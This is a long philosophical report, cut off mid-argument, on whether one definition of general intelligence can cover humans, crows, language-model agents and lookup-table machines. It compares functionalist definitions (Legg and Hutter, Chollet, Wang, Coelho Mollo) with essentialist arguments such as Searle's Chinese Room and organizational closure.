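# Functionalism and Essentialism about General Intelligence: Whether One Definition Can Cover Humans, Animals and Machines

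## The question and its terms

General intelligence is, roughly, competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. The usual illustration is that a bee builds hives but not dams, and a beaver builds dams but can't learn to build a hive, while a human can learn to do both by watching them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter drafted in 2011, use this contrast to explain what "general" adds to "artificial general intelligence". They grant that even human intelligence may not be truly general, since people are better at some cognitive tasks than at others.

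That description leaves open what can have the competence, and philosophers and scientists disagree about this. Functionalists hold that what a capacity does in solving problems and pursuing goals determines whether it is intelligence. Essentialists hold that only beings of a certain nature can be intelligent, whatever other things can do. Some philosophers take general intelligence to be the capacity to reason with others, and some deny that humans, animals and machines share any one thing that deserves the name. In this report, "host" is a neutral word for anything that has intelligence or is said to have it, whether an animal, a person, a machine or a group.

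Four hosts make the disagreement concrete. The first is an adult human, whose general intelligence nobody disputes. The second is a New Caledonian crow, which trims a twig into a hook and uses it to fish a grub out of a hole. The crow has no language, and its brain differs a good deal from a human one. The third is a language-model agent, a program built around a large neural network trained on text. It is not alive, but it can use tools such as a browser or a code editor, and it carries out long tasks of many steps with little help. The fourth is a machine with a lookup table that holds a sensible next reply, worked out in advance by somebody, for every possible conversation so far. The machine only finds the right entry and prints it.

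The American philosopher Ned Block introduced the lookup table in 1981, as a challenge to the idea that sensible output is enough for intelligence, and philosophers have called it Blockhead ever since. Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, describes a version that runs a whole human body. A surgeon takes out the brain and connects the body by radio to a computer with an enormous workbook of spreadsheets. Each row of a sheet has three cells: a code for a possible state of the senses, a code for what the muscles should do in response, and the number of the sheet to open next. At every moment the computer looks up the current sensory state, sends the matching signal to the muscles and turns to the new sheet. The third cell matters more than it seems to. With a single sheet the same input would always bring the same output, and the body could never learn anything.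 With enough sheets, the body behaves exactly as it would have behaved under its old brain, and would do so in any situation whatever. (Building the thing would take more resources than the physical universe contains, as Pelczar says, so its only use is to test definitions.)

### Role and realizer

A mousetrap is anything that turns a free mouse into a caught one. That job is its role, and the things that can do it, such as a spring-loaded bar or a sheet of glue, are the role's realizers. The bar and the glue are equally mousetraps. Replacing a trap's wooden board with a plastic one changes only its material, while replacing its spring with glue also changes its mechanism. People who say that "what it's made of doesn't matter" often confuse these two changes, and much of the argument about machines depends on distinguishing them.

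Functionalists apply the idea to minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses the admittedly simplistic example of pain, defined as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, some anxiety and, unless a stronger desire prevents it, wincing or moaning. If a certain kind of nerve activity plays this role in humans, humans are in pain when it occurs, and a Martian with a silicon-based state that plays the same role is in pain too. A mental role, unlike a mousetrap's, normally includes relations to other inner states, such as the belief and desire in this example, so a functionalist need not think that a mind is only outward behaviour.

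Functionalists disagree about what the word "pain" then names. Role functionalists say that it names the property of having a state that plays the role, which the human and the Martian literally share. Realizer functionalists say that it names the state that plays the role, so pain in humans is a different thing from pain in Martians. The difference is quite large when the subject is intelligence. A realizer functionalist can accept everything a role functionalist believes about what the crow does, and why, and still think that the crow and the human share only a description that fits two different things.

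Multiple realizability is the thesis that different physical structures can produce the same capacity. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives the example of memory. Humans remember using the hippocampus, while bees use their mushroom bodies, which are very different structures. Water is the standard contrast, because all water is H2O and all H2O is water. In 1967, Hilary Putnam became the first to argue that mental states are multiply realizable. Mammals, reptiles and mollusks can all be hungry, but mammals have a cortex and reptiles don't, so he thought it unlikely that one kind of brain state underlies hunger in all of them.

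For most theorists this is an empirical claim. It can be false either because the capacity is not the same or because the realizers do not differ in a way that matters. Experimenters once redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could apparently still see. That looks like sight with a new realizer. But Polger reports that sceptics point out that the rewired animals saw much worse than normal ferrets, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy distinctive of visual cortex. So the capacity may not have been quite the same, and the realizer may not have been very different. Anyone who says that a machine and a human have the same intelligence in different material has to rule out both possibilities.

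### From behaviourism to organicism

Pelczar arranges views about how much of what goes on inside a host belongs to the role on a line from liberal to conservative, and illustrates the two ends with an exchange from June 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, had told the *Washington Post* that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He said that he judged this by talking to it, and that it didn't matter to him whether a person had a brain made of meat or a billion lines of code. Block replied on Twitter that the only systems anyone is sure are sentient process information mainly by electrochemical signals, and that it would be foolish to think this unimportant.

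Lemoine's end of the spectrum is behaviourism. For a behaviourist, a host needs only the right dispositions, meaning what it does and what it would do in other circumstances. Something inside the host has to sustain those dispositions, but it doesn't matter what that is or how it does so.

The next position is input-output functionalism, which Pelczar himself defends. On this view the host needs a brain, natural or artificial, and what matters is how the states of the brain's output surface (in an animal, the neurons that send signals to the muscles) depend on earlier states of its input surface (the neurons that receive signals from the senses). Whatever lies between the surfaces is irrelevant. In practice this view is close to behaviourism, but the two can differ over a brain with no body attached. Such a brain still has its input and output surfaces, so it could qualify under input-output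 functionalism even though it has no body with which to behave.

Mainstream functionalists, whom Pelczar takes to be the majority today, require more. In their view, the host's internal organization, including the detailed processing between input and output, has to resemble a human brain's in the right respects, though they disagree about how closely. The material doesn't matter to them, so an inorganic artifact with the right organization would have a mind. But they hold that two systems could have exactly the same inputs and outputs while only one had a mind.

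Organicism, the view at Block's end, is that a host must be a biological organism to have a mind comparable to a human one. On this view, a robot that ran every algorithm a human brain runs, along the same pathways, would still lack such a mind because it wouldn't run them through the biological processes that brains use.

The lookup table divides these views into two groups. Behaviourists and input-output functionalists have to say that the body under the workbook's control has a mind just like that of the person whose brain it replaced. Mainstream functionalists and organicists say it has no mind. The language-model agent is harder to place. Pelczar imagines a humanoid robot whose brain runs on some successor of GPT and matches a human brain input for input and output for output, and he thinks mainstream functionalists should deny, or at least doubt, that it has a mind. Real agents don't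 match a human brain's inputs and outputs, since most of them have no eyes or muscles. For them the input-output functionalist has to rely on the other half of the definition, that systems with similar input-output properties have correspondingly similar mental ones. The same is true for the crow, which responds like a human in some ways but not in many others. How much similarity is enough, and in which respects, remains to be argued, and Pelczar does not think anyone can yet judge whether existing language models are cognitive agents.

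This line ranks views about what it takes to have a *conscious, intelligent* mind, which combines a question about consciousness with one about intelligence. Block's remark about LaMDA concerned only sentience. Pelczar separates the two questions when he argues for his own view. He identifies cognitive properties, such as having beliefs or being intelligent, with input-output properties, but he claims only that the laws of nature tie conscious experience to input-output properties. A person could also take a different position on each question without contradiction, for example by being an organicist about pain and an input-output functionalist about problem-solving.

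### What "essentialism" means here

Functionalists and essentialists can agree that intelligence has an essence, but they disagree about where it lies. An essence is whatever makes a thing the kind of thing it is, and a role can be an essence. Aristotle, whose theory of the soul the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the earliest ancestor of functionalism, identified a thing's form with the power that lets it do its defining job, such as cutting for an axe or seeing for an eye. A functionalist can likewise say that intelligence has a definite essence, namely a certain role, and that anything that fills the role is intelligent. The people called essentialists put the essence in the host instead. They may say that the host has to be alive, or that it has to work by the biochemistry of brains.

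The label "essentialist" comes mostly from critics. People who think that only organisms can be intelligent seldom use it for themselves, and opponents who apply it to them are usually accusing them of anthropocentrism, of treating a feature that humans merely happen to have as a condition of intelligence. Block called theories "chauvinistic" when they excluded creatures for having the wrong insides, and "liberal" when they included things with no mentality at all, such as the economy of Bolivia. A theory that locates the essence of intelligence in a functional role can still face either charge. If the role includes every fine detail of human psychology, the theory excludes creatures that share only the rough pattern, which makes it as restrictive as essentialism.

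We also can't tell which side a person is on from their verdict on machines. Pelczar distinguishes Block from Rosa Cao, a philosopher who agrees that biology matters. Block thinks biology contributes something beyond any function it performs, while Cao thinks it is necessary only because no other material can perform the functions. Both might say no to the language-model agent, but only Block locates the essence in the host, because Cao would have to withdraw her answer if engineers found another material that could perform the functions.

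### Sentience and sapience

"Sentience" and "sapience" also cause trouble because different authors use them for different things. In *Making It Explicit*, the American philosopher Robert Brandom uses "sentience" for the condition of being awake and aware, which humans share with animals such as cats, and "sapience" for understanding. The paper *Making Hegel's inferentialism explicit* describes his whole project as a shift of attention from sentience to sapience, from conscious experience to the norms of reasoning implicit in the use of language. In a later set of lectures, Brandom (2018) again contrasts sapience with "the mere sentience we share with many nonlinguistic animals". He ties the meaning that matters for sapience to a claim's role in reasoning, where the claim can both serve as a reason and need one itself.

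Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish sentience from sapience differently and for another purpose. They want to know which beings have moral status, meaning that they count morally in their own right. They define sentience as the capacity for experience, such as feeling pain and suffering, and sapience as a set of capacities that go with higher intelligence, such as self-awareness and being an agent who responds to reasons.

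The two pairs of definitions are similar enough to be confused. A creature that is awake and can tell food from danger is sentient in Brandom's sense. It is sentient in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's sense only if it feels like something to be that creature, which is a further question. Brandom's test for sapience is comparatively strict. The crow fails it, however clever its hook, because it has no language and gives no reasons. Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat sapience as a set of capacities, and a host might have only some of them. They allow that great apes may have some, and a similar case could presumably be made for the crow. Their set includes self-awareness, which is ambiguous. If it means an awareness that the host feels from the inside, then sapience without sentience is impossible by definition, and no observation of any machine could bear on the matter. If it means only that the host keeps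 track of itself and its own states, then whether sapience can exist without sentience remains an open question.

To limit confusion, this report uses "sentience" for the capacity to feel or have experiences, and "sapience" for the capacity to understand, judge and act for reasons. An adult human has both. These definitions leave open whether an agent could be sapient without being sentient.

### Three readings of "common denominator"

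Whether humans, animals and machines have a common denominator is at least three questions: whether one definition covers every intelligent system, whether one kind of mechanism is at work in all of them, and whether all of them can be placed on one scale.

Things that fit the same definition can work by different mechanisms, as the mousetraps do, and as memory in humans and bees does if Polger's example holds up. They also may not share a scale. Suppose everyone agreed that general intelligence is competence across many kinds of task, and two hosts took two tests, one scoring 9 and 2, the other 2 and 9. Neither is ahead until somebody decides how much each test should count. If the first test gets weight *w* and the second 1 − *w*, the totals are 7*w* + 2 and 9 − 7*w*, so the first host scores higher exactly when *w* is more than one half. The agreed definition doesn't specify *w*, and real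 hosts such as the crow and the agent differ on many more than two tasks.

A definition could instead start from mechanism. But even if every intelligent host ever found ran on electrochemical signals, that wouldn't show what intelligence is, because the brain stem uses the same kind of signalling to control breathing and the hypothalamus uses it to regulate body temperature. It wouldn't provide a scale for intelligence either, since two people whose brains work in the same way can have the lopsided scores of the last example.

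Finally, a scale can exist without the other two. If a woman and a lookup table that stores the replies she would have given take the same written test, they get the same mark. They sit at the same point on one scale, though the processes that produce their answers have nothing in common. Mainstream and input-output functionalists disagree about whether the mark measures *intelligence* in both cases.

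A functionalist needs a yes only to the question about definition, and can answer no to the questions about a common mechanism and a single scale. An organicist also requires the definition to mention what kind of thing the host is. Someone who says that there is no common denominator might be denying any of the three. They would need counterexamples to reject a definition, evidence from inside brains and networks to reject a common mechanism, and test results that don't fit one ranking to reject a single scale.

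## The functionalist view: intelligence is defined by what it does

Functionalists, then, need one definition that covers every kind of intelligent system without referring to any particular kind. Ordinary usage gives them some reason to look for one. The computer scientist Pei Wang points out in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that people discuss animal, group and extraterrestrial intelligence, and that anyone who finds these discussions meaningful has accepted a general concept of intelligence, with human intelligence as one case. He compares intelligence with flight. An engineer can reasonably aim "to fly" or "to fly like a bird", but one who confuses the two goals will reject good designs just because they don't resemble birds.

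In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang applies this view to aliens. An intelligent alien would have its own evolutionary history and probably be better than humans at some things and worse at others, so similarity to humans would be a poor test of its intelligence. Wang thinks observers would have to check whether it could adapt to a new environment. This is a good argument against definitions that mention humans, but a much weaker one against organicism, since the alien would presumably be an organism too. Functionalists therefore also need a reason to leave the host out of the definition altogether.

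### Five requirements and four marks

The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo, in *Intelligent Behaviour*, looks for that reason in what scientists need the concept for. Psychologists, students of animal behaviour and AI researchers all use the word "intelligence", and they can't compare their results unless they mean roughly the same thing by it. He lists five requirements for a shared concept.

Species-neutrality means that the notion of intelligence must not favour one species in advance. People have often used language, chess or formal logic as the test of intelligence, mainly because humans are capable of them. Coelho Mollo objects that this ties intelligence to the needs and abilities of a single species without justification. It also means researchers can study other animals only by comparing them to a standard that has little to do with how those animals live.

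Origin-neutrality applies the same idea to the difference between evolved and manufactured things. Machines may have abilities and goals very unlike those of organisms, and a researcher whose concept of intelligence is centred on biology could easily overlook a form that only machines have.

The requirement of multiple realizability rules out favouring any one mechanism. Coelho Mollo applies it to both physical structure and internal organization, which puts him at odds with mainstream functionalists, who think the right organization is necessary. He would drop the requirement if researchers discovered that only one kind of organization can produce intelligence, but he asks that nobody assume this from the start.

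An essentialist might object, with some justification, that these requirements settle the dispute in advance. But Coelho Mollo rules out only an *a priori* preference, so someone could still present evidence that only living things behave intelligently. Probably the best argument for a definition that doesn't specify a host is that including "living" in the definition would rule out intelligent machines by stipulation, whatever the facts about any machine.

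The remaining two requirements keep the notion from becoming empty or eccentric. Epistemic distinctiveness means that "intelligence" has to help explain something that "cognition" and "rationality" don't already explain. Responsiveness to scientific practice means that the notion should refine what scientists already mean by the word. So Coelho Mollo reviews existing definitions and finds more agreement than people usually notice, because the same four features keep coming up.

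His own characterization restates those features as marks of behaviour. A system is intelligent if, often enough, its behaviour is

- general, meaning appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
- flexible, meaning that it changes appropriately when circumstances are new, changed or uncertain;
- goal-directed, meaning appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, meaning that it changes appropriately in the light of the system's past dealings with the world.

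Flexibility and adaptivity are easy to confuse. A crow that drops a bent twig and picks up a stiffer one is being flexible. If it goes straight for the stiff twig the next day because of its experience with the bent one, it is being adaptive.

The word "appropriate" appears in all four marks, and what is appropriate depends on the system's needs, body and goals. Applying the marks therefore takes more than observation. To judge whether a behaviour is goal-directed, an observer must first decide which goals the system plausibly has, and people disagree a good deal about the goals of cells and computer programs.

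Coelho Mollo insists that this is not a strict definition. He doubts that interesting scientific concepts often have necessary and sufficient conditions, and he offers the marks as symptoms. A doctor can diagnose measles from a rash without thinking that measles is a rash, or that everybody with measles has one. Similarly, a person with locked-in syndrome may be unable to behave at all, but Coelho Mollo allows observers to judge her intelligent on other grounds, such as her belonging to a type that typically behaves intelligently. The kind of host is only evidence of intelligence here. He is also untroubled by the lookup table, since he expects any operational test to fail in some contrived cases.

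The comparison with measles is imperfect because a single virus causes the rash, whereas Coelho Mollo doesn't claim that intelligent behaviour has a single cause. Many cognitive scientists think the cause is computation over internal representations, states that stand in for things in the environment. He thinks this explains at most some intelligence. Very general and flexible behaviour may well depend on representations that the system can store and recombine, roughly as speakers recombine words, but something more like a map may be enough for navigating or keeping track of companions. So he proposes one description for all intelligent systems, but thinks several mechanisms may produce the behaviour it describes.

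### Which role counts

People who agree that the host is irrelevant still disagree about which role defines intelligence. Wang sorts the options by describing any system in terms of its inputs (*P*), internal states (*S*) and outputs (*A*), then asking in what respect a machine would have to resemble a human to count as intelligent.

| Kind of definition | What has to resemble the human case | Wang's worry |
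|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inputs, internal states and outputs: *P*, *S* and *A* | It treats the human brain as the only possible model |
| Behaviour | Inputs and outputs: *P* and *A* | Human behaviour also reflects human biology and culture |
| Capability | The solution to a given problem: one item of *P* and one of *A* | Nobody can say which problems require intelligence |
| Function | The mapping from a problem to a solution, as in planning or learning | It breaks intelligence into parts that don't fit back together |
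| Principle | The mapping from a whole history of inputs to a whole history of outputs | Many researchers doubt that anything so varied has a neat principle |

Wang's labels "function" and "behaviour" can mislead here. He uses "function" to mean a separate cognitive function such as planning, so a functionalist need not prefer that row. His "behaviour" row is for definitions that require behaviour like a human's, which Coelho Mollo's marks do not.

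Wang puts his own definition and the work of Marcus Hutter in the last row, where the other definitions that functionalists tend to favour also fit best. These definitions all concern how a system's behaviour over time depends on its experience, but they differ in what counts towards its intelligence.

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about seventy definitions from the literature into one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also expressed this definition as a formula. Under it, an agent's intelligence depends only on the results it achieves.

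Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task can be misleading evidence of intelligence, because there is more than one way to achieve it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with a general ability that would have worked for many other things, and we are right to infer that she is intelligent. A chess program may have no such ability. Its developers can reach nearly any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data, in which case the program's skill mostly reflects their own intelligence. Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

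François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalize from that experience. Two systems with the same skills today can therefore differ in intelligence because they acquired those skills differently, so an observer needs to know something about their past. A fair test has to use tasks that are new to both the system and its developers.

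Chollet's definition isn't entirely neutral between species and would be a poor standard for a crow, because by "generality" he means the ability to handle new tasks within the range of human experience. He acknowledges that this is "general" only in a limited sense. In *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 reply written as a dialogue, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it.

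Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has finite processing power and must work in real time and be open to tasks that nobody prepared it for, so it can't count on knowing the right procedure or having time to carry it out. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, combines Legg and Hutter's definition with Chollet's and takes general intelligence to be the capacity to acquire and use competences in any domain "given sufficient time and information". Wang, by contrast, assumes that time and information are insufficient.

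For Wang, a system has adapted if it adjusts sensibly to its past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. He contrasts intelligence with having a fixed ability, which he calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. A fixed ability is usually simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, and neither intelligence nor a fixed ability is useful in a completely unpredictable one.

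Fields and Levin (2022) give the broadest functional definition in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*. They define intelligence as competence in navigating a space, which is any collection of states with some measure of how far apart they are. Physical space is one example. Another is the set of all possible patterns of gene activity in an organism, which they think cells navigate.

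Fields and Levin's most striking example is a flatworm. Barium blocks the channels that let potassium through the worm's cell membranes, and the worm's head quickly degenerates. If the rest of the worm stays in the barium solution, it grows a new head that barium doesn't harm. Only a handful of genes differ in activity between the two heads. These worms don't meet barium in the wild, so evolution can't have prepared them for it specifically, and the cells don't have time to try every combination of gene activity. Nobody knows how they find the right one. Fields and Levin suggest that the cells may recognize the damage as a type of problem they have already evolved to solve. If so, Wang might well call the response instinct.

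In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin explains that this kind of competence comes in degrees. A dog that wants something behind a fence may first have to move away from it to get around the fence. The better a system is at accepting such temporary losses to avoid getting stuck in a spot that is only better than its surroundings, the more intelligent it is.

### AIXI and NARS

Two artificial systems show how much the choice of role can matter. The first, AIXI, is Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. It is designed for an unknown environment that follows some computable pattern, possibly with an element of chance. It weights the predictions that fit everything it has observed so far in favor of simpler ones, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. These calculations require infinite computing power, so nobody can build AIXI.

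NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is Wang's design for a thinking machine. Its speed and memory are limited, and new tasks can arrive before it finishes earlier ones. It starts with rules for reasoning but few skills, records how much evidence it has for each belief, and divides its time between tasks by priority. If the same task comes up twice, NARS may handle it differently the second time because it has learned something in between.

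Suppose AIXI and NARS each get a task with a thousand possible plans, the best of which is worth 100 points. AIXI evaluates all thousand and scores 100. NARS has time to evaluate only twenty, so it starts with those most like plans that worked before, and it scores 90. Suppose also that they began with the same knowledge and have had the same experience, and that the pattern is similar on other tasks.

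AIXI is more intelligent than NARS on Legg and Hutter's definition, because it achieves more. They considered adding resource limits to their definition and decided that this would be "either superfluous, or wrong". NARS is more intelligent on Wang's definition, because AIXI lacks knowledge but never lacks resources, so it meets only half of his condition. Only NARS had to work out which 980 plans to ignore, and for Wang, working that out is what takes intelligence. He notes that most people wouldn't call it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility.

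Chollet's definition probably also ranks AIXI first, but for a different reason. His measure accounts for prior knowledge and experience, and he treats computational efficiency separately, so AIXI ranks first because it gained more skill from the same experience. Fields and Levin's definition also favours AIXI in this space, because AIXI gets closer to the goal. However, they describe search as taking effort and memory, and an agent with an infinite supply of both isn't the kind they have in mind.

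The two definitions give different rankings if an ordinary program replaces AIXI and scores 100 because its developers let it practise a million times on every kind of task in the test, while NARS had ten tries at each. The program still ranks first under Legg and Hutter's definition, at least over this range of tasks, but NARS now ranks first under Chollet's.

Ordinary usage doesn't settle who is right. Wang points out that intelligence tests have time limits. But a student isn't stupid because she needs all night to find a proof, and Legg and Hutter are right that people often judge a solution without asking what resources it took. Wang doesn't think any working definition is the correct one. He compares them on four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set for defining scientific concepts: similarity to common usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. He grants that Legg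 and Hutter's definition does well on exactness and simplicity, but thinks it does less well on the other two. He says that how much weight to give each requirement is a subjective choice.

The slogan that intelligence "is what it does" is incomplete, because which of two systems ranks as more intelligent can depend on whether we count the practice or computing they needed. This counts against functionalists who think they already have the one right definition. It doesn't help essentialists much, since nobody in this dispute needs to know what AIXI or NARS is made of.

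### Bacteria and thermostats

A more familiar objection is that definitions like these count far too many things as intelligent. A thermostat would qualify, because it has something like a goal, measures how far the room is from it and acts to close the gap. Fields and Levin would accept this result, since they count implanted insulin pumps as "simple robots navigating a problem space". They want a continuum from very simple systems to human minds.

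Page (2026) also considers very simple organisms in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*. He proposes six computations that every adaptive system has to perform, including adjusting to what it encounters, and he chose his candidates partly by asking whether an amoeba could do them. If he is right, a definition of intelligence in terms of adaptation alone would cover single cells.

Coelho Mollo considers two replies. The liberal reply is to accept that nearly everything has some intelligence, though most things have very little. He prefers a conservative reply, on which a system counts as intelligent only if its behaviour is general and flexible beyond a certain threshold. The threshold is vague, and where it lies depends on how much scientists can explain by calling a system intelligent.

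Coelho Mollo argues for the conservative view on grounds of epistemic distinctiveness, meaning that calling a system intelligent should add something to calling it cognitive. On the broad views of cognition he favours, bacteria, fungi and plants may well be cognitive systems, and calling them slightly intelligent too would add no information. A liberal could distinguish the slight intelligence of a bacterium from the kind that interests psychologists, but Coelho Mollo replies that this would just restate the conservative view. He would still accept that bacteria are intelligent if researchers found that they often behave in general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive ways.

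Coelho Mollo doesn't discuss thermostats, but his marks of intelligence exclude them. A thermostat does one job, in one way, and learns nothing from doing it. A newer model that learns its owner's habits is slightly adaptive but still isn't general. The same goes for a program that only recognizes objects in pictures. He also excludes the game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo, though he is willing to call their choices of move rational.

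The reply is less decisive for cells, because Fields and Levin can claim to pass the test that it sets. They say that talk of goals and intelligence in living tissue is worth as much as the prediction and control it makes possible, and they can point to results. By disturbing the electrical signals between a flatworm's cells, experimenters have permanently changed the number of heads that the worm regrows, which makes sense if the cells store a target shape and work towards it. Still, "goal-directed" seems to do all the explaining in that experiment. The cells can reach their target from many starting points, but nothing in the result requires them to be competent at many kinds of task, so Coelho Mollo could accept the experiment and keep his threshold where it is. The price is that the threshold may move as scientists' interests change, and that two scientists with different interests may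 draw it in different places without either being mistaken. (Some critics, including the philosopher Reza Negarestani, think that definitions of this sort are too thin wherever the threshold lies.)

### The four hosts

A functionalist of this kind readily counts human adults as intelligent, because they constantly show all four marks. Whether the crow counts depends on how widely its competence extends. Its lack of language and its unusual brain don't matter in themselves. If it can solve problems only with twigs and grubs, it falls short on generality. If it can handle many unfamiliar problems, it is intelligent, though probably less generally so than a human. Wang would also ask how the crow came to trim twigs, because an inherited skill would be instinct, however clever it looks.

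It is equally irrelevant that the language-model agent isn't alive. An agent that completes long and varied tasks with little help has a strong claim to generality and flexibility, and therefore to some intelligence on Legg and Hutter's definition and probably on Coelho Mollo's. The other two marks, having goals and adapting, are more debatable. The agent's goals usually come from a user, and people may disagree about whether that makes them its own. If its network stays fixed after training, it can adapt only through the record it keeps of its work, which may be enough within one task but not across tasks. Chollet would want to know how much of its skill came from the training data, and would test it on tasks that neither it nor its developers had seen. A functionalist can therefore count the agent as intelligent under one definition and not yet under another, and new evidence about its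 performance could change either answer.

Opinion is most divided on the lookup table. If it existed, its conversation would show the four marks as well as a human's does, but Coelho Mollo would treat it as a case his test was never meant to cover. Chollet has firmer grounds for excluding it. He says a program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through every possibility doesn't generalize, because nothing that happens is new to both the program and its maker. The same is true of a table whose maker worked out every reply in advance. The table fails Wang's definition because it already has all the knowledge and resources it will ever need.

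## The essentialist view: intelligence belongs to a certain kind of being

A person can accept everything functionalists say about how well a language-model agent performs and still deny that it is intelligent. Someone who denies this may think that understanding depends on physical powers that brains have and programs lack, that a generally intelligent agent has to be organized like a living thing, or that intelligence belongs to the nature of a person. These are separate ideas that need separate arguments, and they lead to different conclusions about whether the crow is intelligent.

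### Causal powers

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, set out to refute what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that its program also explains how people understand them. His example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, people will say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could answer such questions because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

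Searle imagines doing the program's job himself. He is locked alone in a room and knows no Chinese, so Chinese characters are meaningless squiggles to him. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can follow the rules because they identify symbols only by their shape. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him which shapes to pass back in response to which shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", or that they call the rules "a program" and the symbols he returns "answers".

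Eventually he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers equally well in both languages, though he understands only the English.

His argument, with its positive half included, goes roughly like this:

1. A person could carry out any program by following its rules, without understanding what the symbols mean.
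2. If it is possible to run a program without understanding anything, then running that program is not enough for understanding.
3. So no program is enough for understanding by itself.
4. Brains do produce understanding, and they do it through their physical causes and effects.
5. So anything else that understands must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and it can't get them just by running a program.

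The "systems reply" is directed at the first premise. The man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and according to this reply the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. (Nobody expects a single neuron to understand English, either.)

Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either. Some defenders of the reply say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which symbols follow which. He also thinks the only reason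 to believe the second subsystem understands Chinese is that it gives good answers, and he disputes that good answers are enough.

Searle's answer is weaker than it looks, because the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't imply that nothing inside him understands it. A modern laptop can simulate a computer from the 1990s, and the simulated machine can run out of memory while the laptop has plenty, even though everything in the simulated machine happens inside the laptop. When Searle says that the Chinese subsystem knows only about squiggles, he is describing what the man knows, and his opponents deny that the subsystem's knowledge is the same as the man's. Still, he is right that they can't just point to the Chinese answers to show that the system understands. The systems reply prevents him from proving that the system understands nothing, but it doesn't give a reason to think that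 it does understand.

Mainstream functionalists can reply more easily, by agreeing that the room understands nothing and blaming its internal organization, which is nothing like a Chinese speaker's. Searle challenges this answer in his response to another objection, the "brain simulator reply", which imagines a program that copies the firing of every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaces the room with a huge set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to one synapse. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and the right Chinese answers come out. Searle thinks it absurd that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes copy the formal pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce understanding. A mainstream functionalist has to say either that the pipes understand or that they lack some part of the organization that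 matters.

Searle leaves open whether things other than brains could have the relevant powers. He allows that Martians might understand things with brains made of different stuff, and he treats this as an empirical question, like whether some chemical other than chlorophyll could support photosynthesis. He also says that an artificial machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could think. His view is therefore less restrictive than Block's organicism, and it gives him a good answer to the charge that he would exclude an intelligent alien. Searle attributes mental states to dogs and apes partly because nothing else makes sense of their behaviour and partly because they are made of the same sort of stuff as people. Only the first reason would apply to an alien with a strange chemistry. But Searle says he would attribute mental states even to a robot because of its behaviour, until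 he learned that a formal program accounted for all of it, and presumably he would judge the alien in the same way.

The more serious problem is that he doesn't identify the powers. He calls it trivial that anything that understands must have powers equal to the brain's, and it is, just as it's trivial that any sleeping pill must have the power to cause sleep. Nobody can use this requirement to test whether something other than a brain understands. His argument against programs may be good, but it doesn't explain what to look for instead.

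Searle's Chinese Room argument is mainly about intentionality, the property a thought has of being about something, such as hamburgers, rather than about consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that a robot might have a dog's level of consciousness without understanding language. In this report's terms, the argument concerns sapience, and whether understanding needs feeling is a separate question. The argument doesn't address general intelligence in the sense of competence, because Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect. Someone who accepts Legg and Hutter's definition could agree with him that the room understands nothing and still call it intelligent, at least within the range of tasks it can do.

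### Living organization

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), the computer scientist Andrea Roli, the philosopher Johannes Jaeger and the biologist Stuart Kauffman ask whether a computer can want anything, whereas Searle asks whether it means anything by its symbols. They start from a list of abilities that make up general intelligence, including reasoning, learning, coping with ambiguity and "autonomously defining and adjusting goals". They think this last ability has a precondition that no algorithm meets.

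Unlike a car, which is built in a factory and lasts whether or not anybody drives it, a living cell makes its own parts and soon falls apart if this activity stops. Its enzymes speed up the reactions that build its membrane, the membrane keeps those reactions together, and the reactions supply the materials for more enzymes. Roli and colleagues call this arrangement organizational closure, and they borrow Kant's description of organisms as wholes whose parts exist for and by means of the whole. (*Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of the concept.) A thing organized this way has something at stake in what happens to it, as when a bacterium needs sugar to survive.

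Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. A generally intelligent agent chooses and adjusts its own goals.
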